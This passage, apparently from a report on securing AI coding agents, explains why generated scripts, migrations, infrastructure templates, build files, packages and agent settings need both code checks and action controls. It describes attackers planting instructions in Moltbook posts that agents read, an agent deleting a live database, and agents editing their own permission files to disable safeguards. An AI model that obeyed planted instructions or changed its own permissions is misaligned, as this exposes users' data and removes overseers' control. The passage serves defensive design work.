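A flaw in code can also let attackers hijack agents. Because strangers could rewrite Moltbook's posts, they could have planted instructions for the thousands of agents that read them. The owners of those agents could not check Moltbook's code, so their only protection was to control what their own agents could do after reading a post. The same attack can therefore involve two organisations that can each apply only one of the safeguards. Conversely, someone whose personal data is in a vibe-coded application cannot control the agent that built it, and depends on someone else to have checked the code.

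### Code that is also an action

Some generated files take effect now, through the agent, and will also take effect later, through someone else. These files need both a check on the code and a control on the agent's actions.

| Case | When an action control applies | When an output check applies |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | When the agent runs it | Only if somebody keeps it |
| Database migration | When it reaches a database with real data | Before the team merges it |
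| Infrastructure template | If the agent is able to apply it | Before anyone applies it |
| Build workflow file | When the agent sends it to the server | Before the team merges it |
| Package installation | When the installer runs | Before the package ships with the product |
| The agent's own settings file | Before the agent changes it | If the team shares it through the repository |

**A throwaway script** is the simplest case. The agent writes 20 lines to rename some files, runs them and deletes the script. Scanning it for SQL injection wastes time because nobody else will run it, but a mistake in a file path could do real damage, so the right safeguard is a sandbox. People tend to keep useful scripts, though. If a developer puts this one on a server to process files that customers upload, strangers can choose its input, and it needs the same checks as the rest of the product.

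**A database migration** is a set of commands that changes a database's structure. Suppose the agent wants to rename the `reference` column in the invoices table. It could write this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices RENAME COLUMN reference TO invoice_ref;
```

Or it could write this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices DROP COLUMN reference;
ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN invoice_ref text;
```

Both versions leave a column with the new name, and both would pass the same tests on an empty test database. On the live database, the second version erases every invoice's reference. An output check can flag the word `DROP` before the merge, but the code does not show whether the column holds anything valuable. That depends on the database, so a control also has to act when somebody applies the migration.

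Replit's current design has both stages. Replit's *Development and production* says that the agent cannot modify the live database. It can change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the application. Before that happens, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the application on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. The user still has to confirm when a column has only been renamed, or the data in it is lost.

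Separating the databases therefore prevents another deletion like Lemkin's, but a careless approval could still destroy a column. Publishing also copies row-level security rules but not grants, which are permissions attached to database accounts. An application that relies on grants could pass a security test in development and be open to attack once live, so it is better to run the test on the migrated copy.

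An infrastructure template describes the servers, storage and networks that a cloud provider should create. One line in it can make a folder of invoice PDFs public, and a check on the code can find that line before anyone applies the template. But if an agent has credentials to apply the template, the folder may be public before a reviewer sees the line. With many tools, removing a database from the template also deletes the real database the next time someone applies it. The diff then contains only removed lines, so a scanner that looks for dangerous code may find nothing to report. These tools can usually list what they are about to create and delete, and that list is a better basis for approval than the template.

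A build workflow file tells the build server which commands to run, for instance to test each change. These commands often have access to passwords for publishing the product. On some services, the server runs the commands in the new version of the file as soon as the agent sends a commit, before anyone has reviewed it. Permission to send commits can then let the agent run commands on the build server. The company can require approval for any commit that changes these files, or withhold the passwords from builds of unreviewed code. It should also check the file before merging it, because its commands will then run on every colleague's changes.

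Installing a package can do harm on the developer's machine immediately, and the package may do more harm later as part of the product. Looking up the package before installing it partly addresses both risks. A sandbox limits what a malicious installer can steal, but it doesn't protect customers if the package ships with the product.

Editing a settings file that controls the agent's own permissions is the most dangerous of these cases, because one edit can disable the safeguards that would check the next action. The edit may look like any other change to a text file in the project, and a code scanner would not normally flag it because the file is not part of the product. CVE records from 2025 document attacks of this kind on coding agents.

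Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks every tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, but the system's developers assume that nobody has compromised the system that enforces the policy. An agent that can edit its own permissions breaks that assumption. The permission settings should therefore be stored where the agent cannot write, and a person should approve any change to them. If the team shares the settings file through its repository, a reviewer should also check changes in the diff, because otherwise a rule that one developer's agent added would apply to the other developers' agents.
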